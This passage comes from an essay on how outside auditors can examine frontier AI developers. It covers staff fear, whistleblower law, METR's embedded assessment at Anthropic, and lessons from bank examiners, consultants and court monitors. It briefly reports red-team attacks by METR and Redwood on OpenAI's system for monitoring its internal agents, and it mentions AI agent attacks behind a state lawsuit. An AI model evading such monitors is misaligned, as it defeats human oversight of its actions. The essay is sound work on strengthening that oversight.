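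Suppose a fifth of the staff in a large department know that managers ignored a warning. If everyone is willing to talk, an auditor who interviews 12 randomly chosen people has a 93% chance of hearing about it. If three quarters of those who know are too afraid to talk, the chance falls to 46%, and the auditor would need about 52 interviews to bring it back to 93%. The few who talk also take a greater risk, because managers have fewer possible sources to suspect.

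Fear also makes reassuring answers harder to interpret. Frightened employees may give high ratings in a survey or not return it, so a lack of complaints, like an empty incident log, could mean either that there are no problems or that nobody reported them. Refusals, nearly identical answers, and repeated questions about who will read the notes are therefore evidence that staff may be afraid. METR has interviewed staff at Anthropic, and its readers would need to know how safe those employees felt speaking openly.

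Nuclear power experts call a workplace where people are afraid to report problems a "chilled work environment". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) links severe safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), from the same organisation, reports that surveys of the regulator's own employees also found an unacceptably high share who feared reprisals.

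Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research contains such rules, which may prevent another dispute about unapproved channels. But they won't encourage anyone to report a manager, because employees outside the approved group can't talk to the auditors in confidence.

### Legal protection for people who talk

The most directly relevant law in the United States is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how the company is responding to their report.

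The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an accountant who notices that the safety team has lost its budget. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include private auditors such as METR or Apollo, so an engineer who tells METR about an ignored warning has less protection under the law than one who tells the attorney general.

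Other laws may help in particular cases. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and in 2025 US senators introduced a bill to give nationwide protection to people who report AI risks. On 31 October 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Such a letter puts public pressure on a company but gives its employees no new rights.

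California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why an investigator may need such witnesses. To prove its claim about the company's internal culture, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would need evidence of what people knew and how they weighed safety against speed. The Hugging Face attack alone can't prove that claim, because a company that took safety seriously could also have made a technical mistake.

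According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested either side's claims. An employee covered by SB 53 could lawfully tell Bonta's office about a danger or violation that those documents leave out. The employee would have equal protection in an interview with a private auditor only if the state legislature added auditors to the list of people who may receive such a report.

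## Inspection visits and evaluators based inside the company

Auditors who work inside a company, whether for a week's inspection or for months, can collect evidence that nobody would give them in a document. For example, an employee who would never ask for an interview with an auditor may still mention a problem to one over lunch. But the auditors' presence also changes how employees behave and, over time, how the auditors themselves think.

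### What an auditor learns by being there

People talk more freely in unscheduled conversations. An auditor who eats with the engineers may hear that one team stopped filling in a safety form months ago, and can then check the records for it. Such remarks are only leads, because the speaker may be joking or repeating a rumour. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research removes most of the benefit of informal conversation, because Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee outside the approved group.

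Auditors who attend meetings can notice things that the minutes leave out. In the hypothetical release described earlier, the file shows that the committee answered the safety lead's objection on 16 March by pointing to a new filter. An auditor in the room might have noticed that the head of product spoke first, that nobody asked whether the filter had been tested, and that the engineer who found the problem was absent.

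An auditor with access to the company's internal chat can follow a dispute as it happens. Someone who reads the same messages after an accident already knows which warning mattered, and may wonder how anyone missed it. An auditor who was there at the time has also seen the many other warnings that came to nothing, and can judge more fairly whether a reasonable manager would have picked out the important one.

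An auditor based inside the company can also ask follow-up questions the same afternoon. People who send a company written questions often learn from the answers that they should have asked something else. METR and Redwood Research got a fuller set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because they went back to OpenAI a third time.

### How people behave during an inspection

The best evidence on how inspectors affect the people they watch comes from hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, makes an unannounced inspection of each one every 18 to 36 months. Its inspectors stay for about a week and observe much of what the hospital does. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used these visits as a natural experiment. Patients don't know when inspectors will arrive, so those admitted during an inspection should be about as ill as those admitted shortly before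 or after it.

The researchers examined admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during inspections with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. *Hospitals Have Lower Death Rates During Surprise Inspections* (Rapaport, 2017) reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions.

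To test whether such a small gap could be a coincidence, the researchers gave the hospitals random inspection dates 1,000 times and calculated the gap each time. The real gap was larger than 99.5% of those from random dates. It was widest in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The adjusted difference was 0.38 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 260 admissions, though the interval was wide (0.03 to 0.74).

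Hospitals admitted similar numbers of patients during inspections and kept them for a similar time, so they don't seem to have improved their figures by turning people away. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in their other measures, including infections and a standard patient safety index. The researchers could not identify what staff did differently. Jena suggested to Harvard Medical School that greater focus during intense observation may influence doctors' decisions, and Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

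An inspector in one of those weeks would have seen a slightly safer hospital than patients normally used, and the usual safety indicators would not have shown the difference. The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. The true effect may be larger than the study shows, because hospitals know roughly when an inspection is due and may already be more careful in the weeks before it.

Managers at an AI developer may answer warnings faster when they know auditors are in the building, and a release committee may ask for one more test. The auditor can partly correct for this with records from before the visit. Suppose that engineers' warnings waited nine days on average for a reply in the three months before the company heard about the audit, and two days during it. The auditor should report nine days as the company's normal practice, and two days as evidence that it can reply faster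 when it wants to. This works only for behaviour that left a dated record, so it would not show how people treated dissent in unrecorded meetings before the visit.

A longer stay may reduce the problem, because staff with deadlines will find it hard to keep up a performance for months. The hospital study can't confirm this, since the inspections lasted only a week.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

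METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public account of an outsider's extended work at a frontier AI developer. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and sent the company a full report of about 100 pages.

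METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon slow it down. Anthropic supplied:

- test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and information on how much AI agents spent on them
- historical data on how efficiently it trained and ran its models
- figures on training compute, headcount, code production and spending on AI agents
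- an account of which employees had contributed to which advances
- internal surveys and analyses of how much AI helped each team, and documents on research that AI had done by itself.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR, as quoted by thezvi, believed that these two researchers knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They were therefore very useful guides, but METR also learned to interpret the data partly from the people whose work it was assessing.

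METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive, and the interviews were wide-ranging but excluded some sensitive topics. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic also had the right to redact the published report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

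Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
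|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes with the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

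METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR stressed that this guess was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

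Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The estimate that staff were about twelve times as productive with the best internal model came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research might not speed up by as much, because an engineer who finishes the code in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

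METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, such as shortages of data, ideas or computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones, but warned that its "understanding of the status of different bottlenecks changed several times" as more detailed information arrived. If METR had left after a month, it might have published a different answer with the same confidence. There is also no reason to think its view had settled by 29 October, when the assessment happened to end.

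METR at first thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because each further advance tends to take more effort. According to thezvi, an estimate from about six weeks earlier, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. He also notes that Anthropic's recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Inside access provided evidence on this question that outside testing could not, since people who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

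The assessment did not cover Anthropic's safety governance, including who could stop a training run, whether warnings reached that person and whether the company followed its own rules in practice. The most relevant planned check was of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The reason may have been harmless, such as a lack of time, but an organisational auditor would need to know who cancelled the check and why.

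Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in a statement published by ETV Bharat that the eleven-week assessment began well before the company's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. METR's embedded team does not appear to have published any findings by mid-November 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced the team's access. The assessment is therefore evidence of what METR can learn at Anthropic, but not a result of the new arrangement.

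Embedded evaluators could also check whether a company fixes the problems they find. After METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. A team still based at OpenAI could have repeated the attacks to test the patches.

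### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the two main federal supervisors of America's biggest banks, have kept teams in those banks' offices for years. This is the longest record of embedded outsiders in any comparable business, and it includes some expensive failures. Examiners may miss or tolerate a danger because they lack information, fail to understand it, or are unwilling to act on it. Each of these causes would call for a different change to Anthropic's programme.

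In spring 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks will bring down the rest (Beim 2014, testimony to the US Senate). Beim interviewed New York Fed staff about the lessons of the financial crisis, and much of what they told him concerned their own organisation.

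The examiners had offices in the major banks, but many were reluctant to demand changes. According to CU Times (2014), some interviewees blamed this on a lack of seniority and training. Examiners also said it was demoralising when banks complained about their intrusions and senior managers did not back them. Bloomberg News reports that the examiners had to stay on good terms with the bankers to do their work, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help.

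A ProPublica account republished by Common Dreams (2014) describes a culture of groupthink at the New York Fed. Managers decided by consensus and put findings through several rounds of vetting, which watered them down. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. The effect resembles structural secrecy, but the information was lost inside the New York Fed rather than inside the bank it supervised.

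Beim's evidence points mainly to a lack of willingness, and partly to a lack of understanding. Most of it is what staff said after a disaster, when examiners had a reason to blame their managers. But the complaints continued after the crisis. *Senate Hearing 113-570*, the record of a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing, describes former employees' reports that examiners on the Fed's teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were in an internal struggle and that the organisation did not value expertise.

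Getting information was a much bigger problem for the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, though there were about 65 of them. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trades, which involved credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that JPMorgan had left the portfolio out of its regular reports to the OCC, omitted important data as the losses grew, and described the portfolio misleadingly. The OCC learned how serious the problem was only after newspapers wrote about it in April 2012.

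But the examiners had some warnings. In January 2012 the bank's reports showed that the office had broken a limit on value at risk, a measure of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. They also showed that the bank had adopted a new model, which cut the measured risk by about half. The subcommittee found that the OCC raised no concerns about either at the time. As early as 2010, the OCC had told the office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the examiners did not make sure she complied.

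The OCC had 65 people in the building, but it still depended on the bank to tell it that an important portfolio existed, and it did not pursue the clues it had. A larger team alone would not have solved this. An auditor at an AI developer could face the same problem with an unreleased model or a large experiment that nobody mentions. To find it, the auditor would need independent records, such as bills for computing power, and enough time and confidence to ask about discrepancies.

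Supervisors knew about many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and frightened depositors had withdrawn $42 billion in a day. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

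Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they had identified. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal findings about them. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, which might have made it lenient, but Barr's criticism was severe. The review was also partly political, since he put some of the blame on policy changes under his predecessor.

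In these cases, supervisors could demand documents and order banks to make changes, and they still acted too late. METR can do neither at Anthropic. But METR may publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks and practices, while bank supervisors must usually keep their findings secret. Few of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could have known about the 31 open findings. Because METR can publish, Anthropic may have to explain to customers, investors and governments if it ignores METR's advice. The comparison with banks therefore supports Anthropic's programme only if METR is willing to publish its conclusions even when this would damage its relationship with Anthropic.

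### How closeness can change an auditor

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Common Dreams reports that one supervisor at the New York Fed used the term to describe his own experience to Beim. Capture can happen without bribery, because an examiner who works among bankers for years hears their reasons every day and seldom meets the people who would suffer if a bank failed. Examiners may also have good reason to be friendly, since people tell more to someone they like.

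Embedded evaluators at AI developers face similar pressures. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosure helps readers, but they still can't tell whether an evaluator's hope of being invited back affected the wording of a report.

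METR's published work contains some evidence against capture. In its companion review, from the same period of access, METR criticised Anthropic for understating the acceleration in its public risk report. METR also made its internal disagreements public, whereas managers at the New York Fed had looked for consensus. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

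METR was sceptical of a large acceleration at first but ended up with a view that McCandlish said largely matched his own. Anthropic may have shown METR good evidence, or METR's staff may have gradually adopted the outlook of the researchers they met every week. The conclusion was also not clearly against Anthropic's interests. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about AI, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Readers would need to see the underlying evidence to rule out undue influence.

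Moving examiners to another company every few years would limit such influence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, restricts how long its resident inspectors may stay at one plant. But each new examiner would have to learn how the organisation works, and METR's changing view of the bottlenecks suggests that this takes more than a few weeks at an AI developer. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who have never worked at the company challenge the embedded team's draft before the company sees it. These colleagues would need permission to read the evidence.

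Moving examiners out of the building altogether would reduce everyday contact, but they would also lose the conversations and meetings that made being there worthwhile. The United States has considered stronger safeguards to stop banks from winning over their regulators, but Bloomberg News reported that the plan died under President Trump.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but thought the comparison with bank examiners was unfavourable to the company, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. Krell expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. In his experience of security audits, a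 small team finds real problems in the areas it has time to reach, and the client then assumes the rest are safe.

METR's work allows a rough estimate of what six people could do. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to answer a group of closely related questions about research speed. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten investigations of that size. They could study how releases happen, how warnings are passed on and how managers divide computing power, and repeat some of this work when the company reorganised. They could not also examine every model and department, and they would have little time to follow up unexpected leads.

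Other security specialists were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that this was the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared METR's access to seeing how someone arrived at an answer, rather than only reviewing the finished homework. Both remarks give reasons to think the programme has some value, which Krell doesn't deny. His objection concerns how much of the company METR can cover.

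A better reply is that an auditor doesn't have to cover everything. If 5% of decisions bypassed review, the random sample of 59 described earlier would probably include at least one of them, whether the company made two thousand decisions or two hundred thousand. If an auditor needs two days to trace each decision, six people could trace all 59 in about four weeks. Krell's criticism applies to teams that examine whatever they happen to reach and then write as if they had drawn a random sample. But sampling works best for fairly common failures. It would probably miss a single reckless experiment in a department nobody visits, even though that could be the most dangerous event of the year.

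The experience of bank supervision also weakens the argument that effective oversight needs a large team. The 65 examiners at JPMorgan outnumbered METR's staff at Anthropic by more than ten to one, but they did not pursue the clues in the bank's own reports. A small team that can choose its questions, search the records itself and publish unwelcome findings may achieve more than a large one whose managers discourage confrontation. That would not justify a developer keeping the team small as the company grows.

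Krell proposes that Anthropic add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, and regards six evaluators as a pilot. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, including a team led by Faculty. This would add people and expertise, but the teams would need enough contact with each other to notice what none of them has examined. METR could also publish a list of the departments, models and decisions it did not examine. Readers would then know what its conclusions cover, and could check the following year whether the same departments were still on the list.

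## Reviews by consultants, law firms and monitors

Management consultants are hired to identify problems in unfamiliar companies within weeks. Law and accounting firms do similar work after a scandal or on a regulator's orders. Some of these reviews covered organisations with tens of thousands of employees, and enough time has passed to compare their findings with later events.

### A trial of consultants in Indian textile plants

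There is experimental evidence that hired outsiders can find an organisation's faults. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of Indian textile firms and compared them with a control group. According to an earlier version with the same title (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), the researchers approached 66 firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 accepted. Most of those that declined said they did not need help or could not spare their senior managers for a day a week.

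Consultants from a large international firm spent a month diagnosing problems at 14 treatment plants and six control plants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The diagnosis took about 15 consulting days per plant and ended in a report with recommendations. The consultants had chosen 38 practices from their experience of the industry, and they checked which ones each plant followed. These included servicing machines regularly and recording why they broke down. Other practices concerned quality control, stocks of yarn and spare parts, staff, and sales.

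The treatment plants, but not the control plants, then received four months of help carrying out the recommendations. Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. The estimate in the 2011 version was 11%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. According to Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, defects also fell by about a third and annual profits rose by about $325,000 on average.

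Both groups received the diagnosis, so the 17% measures what the four months of help added. But the help consisted of putting the recommendations into practice, which would probably not have raised productivity if the consultants had misjudged the plants. Many of the owners themselves wrongly thought their quality was as good as that of other local firms, so they saw no need for a quality control process.

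The control plants, which received only a report, changed much less. They added about 12% of the 38 practices to those they already followed, while the treatment plants added about 38%. Innovation Growth Lab notes that firms that received only the diagnosis typically did not take up the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined responsibilities. Four of the researchers returned in 2017 and found that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. An auditor who wants an AI developer to change will therefore probably have to come back and check.

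The conditions in this trial favoured the consultants. They had a list of 38 practices that almost every factory in the United States, Europe and Japan follows, and problems such as a disorderly storeroom are easy to see. No such agreed list exists for safe AI developers. The owners also had little reason to hide their faults from people who had come to help them. Bloom and colleagues designed the trial to learn whether management matters, not to evaluate the consultants.

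The researchers paid the whole bill because they worried that firms which paid even part of it would try to direct the work, for example by asking for advice on marketing or finance. The same concern applies to any audit.

### How a hired team learns a company

Consultants work quickly because they read selectively. Ethan Rasiel, a former McKinsey consultant, described the method in *The McKinsey Way* (1999). In the first days, the team writes down a likely answer to the client's question. It then works out what else would have to be true if that answer were right. The team mainly collects evidence on those points, and the client can influence every step of the process.

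| Step | What the team does | What the client can control |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agrees on the question, the period and the parts of the company to examine | Can leave out a department or a difficult year |
| Data request | Sends a list of the documents and figures it needs | Decides what to send, how complete it is and when it arrives |
| Interviews | Questions senior managers, then people who do the work | Can propose the names and ask for a manager or lawyer to be present |
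| Early hypotheses | Writes down likely answers and the evidence that would disprove them | Can supply its own explanation through the first people the team meets |
| Tests | Compares the hypotheses with data, samples of cases and other companies | Sets the budget and deadline, and can refuse further data |
| Report | Discusses a draft, corrects it and delivers the final version | Comments on the draft and usually decides who may read the result |

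A team reviewing the hypothetical release described earlier might start by hypothesising that the company fixes its launch dates before the safety lead sees any test results. If so, server bookings should come before test results in most releases, and objections should rarely change a launch date. The team could check both predictions against the last ten releases in a few days. If objections had delayed several launches, it would drop the hypothesis.

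This saves weeks of reading but makes the first few conversations very important. A team that spends its first week with executives is likely to test the executives' explanation, and because of structural secrecy, executives may be the last to know about a warning that was lost on its way up. The team can reduce this risk by interviewing junior staff in the first week and testing at least one rival explanation.

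Clients often have the most influence at the end of a review. Rasiel advises consultants to take their findings privately to each important manager before the final presentation. These meetings catch errors and prevent surprises, but they also give managers a chance to soften findings about their own departments.

Reviewers sometimes soften their reports in serious ways. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired the accounting and consulting firm PwC to search for payments that might have broken American sanctions, and was going to give PwC's report to regulators. In 2014, New York's Department of Financial Services found that PwC had removed a warning from the report under pressure from the bank's executives. PwC said the report had disclosed the relevant facts, but it paid $25 million and agreed that for two years its regulatory consulting unit would take no new work from institutions the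 department supervised.

Unpaid evaluators also show companies their drafts. METR's agreement with Anthropic to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 let Anthropic review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Three reviews for regulators

A regulator can order a company to undergo a review, but the company may still have a lot of influence over what the reviewer examines.

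In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC, with the FTC's approval, and paid for its work. Facebook's managers described the programme and its controls in writing, and PwC tested whether those controls existed and worked. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

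In December 2015, during that period, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected the data through a personality quiz, which about 270,000 people installed and which also gathered information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data collection affected up to 87 million people. Facebook responded to the report by asking Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but the redacted assessment that the FTC released did not mention the matter. The data collection became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists.

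What Facebook told PwC is not public, so PwC may have lacked the information or considered it outside its task. But the method made such a failure likely, because PwC checked Facebook against the company's own description of its controls and would not have tested for a control that the description left out. The FTC changed the method in 2019, when it fined Facebook $5 billion. The new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and test independently, and forbids it to rely primarily on what managers assert. The FTC can also remove the assessor.

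An auditor who checks an AI developer only against the developer's own safety framework could make the same mistake as PwC. One safeguard is to start with known incidents and ask which control should have caught each one.

The Independent Foreclosure Review was ordered after American banks had signed foreclosure papers without properly checking borrowers' files. In 2011, federal regulators required more than a dozen mortgage companies to hire consultants to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through the companies' mistakes. The companies chose and paid the consultants, who included PwC, Deloitte and Promontory Financial Group, and the regulators approved the appointments.

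By the end of 2012, the consultants had cost the companies about $2 billion and finished only part of the work. In January 2013, the regulators ended the review for most of the companies and accepted payments for borrowers instead. About 4.2 million people shared some $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $860 each. The amounts depended on broad categories, such as how far a foreclosure had gone, because nobody had established how much harm most of these borrowers had suffered.

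In *Foreclosure Review* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the regulators' guidance was complex and in places unclear, and that differences between the consultants' methods made their results hard to compare. At a Senate hearing that April, senators questioned whether consultants the banks had chosen and paid could be independent.

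A random sample of files would have shown much more cheaply how often each company made harmful mistakes, but it could not have identified every borrower who deserved compensation, which was the regulators' aim. To keep their results comparable, auditors of different AI developers should agree on common definitions before they begin.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, had more success with its inquiry into Commonwealth Bank. In August 2017, another government agency accused the bank of breaking money-laundering law more than 50,000 times. APRA then appointed a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability: John Laker, a former head of APRA; Graeme Samuel, a former competition regulator; and Jillian Broadbent, a company director. The panel read internal documents, interviewed people at the bank and studied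 several past failures in detail.

APRA published the panel's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* in May 2018, about eight months after the work began. The panel concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". It found that the bank had become complacent and slow to learn from its mistakes, and that its managers were so collegial that they seldom challenged one another. Directors and executives had not pressed hard enough for fixes for problems the bank's own auditors had reported.

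These findings are much more informative than a statement that controls were working. The panel could explain why nobody had acted on a warning because it traced past failures back through the organisation, whereas PwC had started from Facebook's controls. The panel's task was also easier in one respect, since everyone already knew that something had gone wrong at the bank.

Later events mostly support the view that the inquiry succeeded. The bank accepted the panel's 35 recommendations, and APRA required it to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had made enough progress. Promontory checked the bank's work and reported on it regularly. APRA halved the extra capital in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022. The capital requirement gave the bank a strong financial reason to act, which the Indian control plants lacked when they received their reports. It is harder to say how much the bank's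 culture changed, because APRA judged this partly from the work of a consultant the bank had hired.

APRA also asked 36 other banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the panel's findings, and many reported similar weaknesses. The panel may have described problems common to the whole industry. Another possible explanation, based on Meyer and Rowan's theory, is that the companies had learned which faults a regulator would expect them to admit.

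### A monitor at Apple

A monitor is an outsider placed in a company, usually under a legal settlement, to check that it reforms. Monitors stay longer than consultants and report to a court or government agency, but many of their reports remain secret. In 2017, for example, an American appeals court refused to release the monitor's report on the bank HSBC. Apple's monitor left a much fuller public record. Apple is also more like an AI developer than HSBC is, because it is a secretive technology company.

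In 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor the company's compliance with competition law for two years. Apple soon objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview its chief executive and directors. It also argued that he was exceeding his mandate and asked the courts to stop him.

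An appeals court let the monitorship continue in February 2014, but interpreted the mandate narrowly. Bromwich could assess whether Apple had suitable policies and had trained its staff to understand them, but could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law. This made decoupling hard for him to detect, because a company can have an excellent training programme that people ignore when they negotiate a contract.

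Bromwich's reports to the court described progress with the programme and disputes over documents and interviews. In October 2015, the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship on schedule. It told the court that Apple now had meaningful policies and training, but complained that the company had never accepted a cooperative relationship with its monitor.

The case suggests that legal authority can get an auditor into a company that does not want one. It does not make employees candid, and a determined company can spend months arguing about what the order means. Lawmakers who want organisational audits of AI developers could prevent some of these disputes by specifying in the law that the auditor may examine actual decisions as well as policies. Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous than Bromwich's mandate in some respects, but Anthropic could decline to renew it, whereas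 Apple could not dismiss its monitor.

### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI

OpenAI has had one outside review of its organisation rather than its models. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events and oversaw its work.

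In March 2024, OpenAI announced the outcome of the lawyers' review of Altman's dismissal in a post titled *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with members of the previous board, executives and advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The post said the board had acted on a short timetable and without a full inquiry.

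OpenAI published these conclusions in a few paragraphs, without a report by WilmerHale or any of the evidence. Readers could not tell which questions the lawyers had asked, whether witnesses had disagreed, or whether the summary left out anything unfavourable. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

The review's scope is one reason this matters. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. Both statements could be true, because a board can lose confidence in what its chief executive tells it about safety without objecting to a particular product.

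An organisational auditor would want to know whether the board received accurate information about those processes. WilmerHale may have examined this, since the 30,000 documents it reviewed could well include the relevant messages, but nothing OpenAI published shows whether it did. A law firm owes its duties to its client. If the client wants help deciding whether to keep its chief executive, the lawyers can do excellent work without answering the questions that matter most to the public. They can also keep much of what they learn confidential under legal privilege.

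### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company being reviewed paid for several of these reviews. The cases can't prove that payment caused the reviews' failures, because the reviews also differ in scope, method and powers. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence on the effect of payment.

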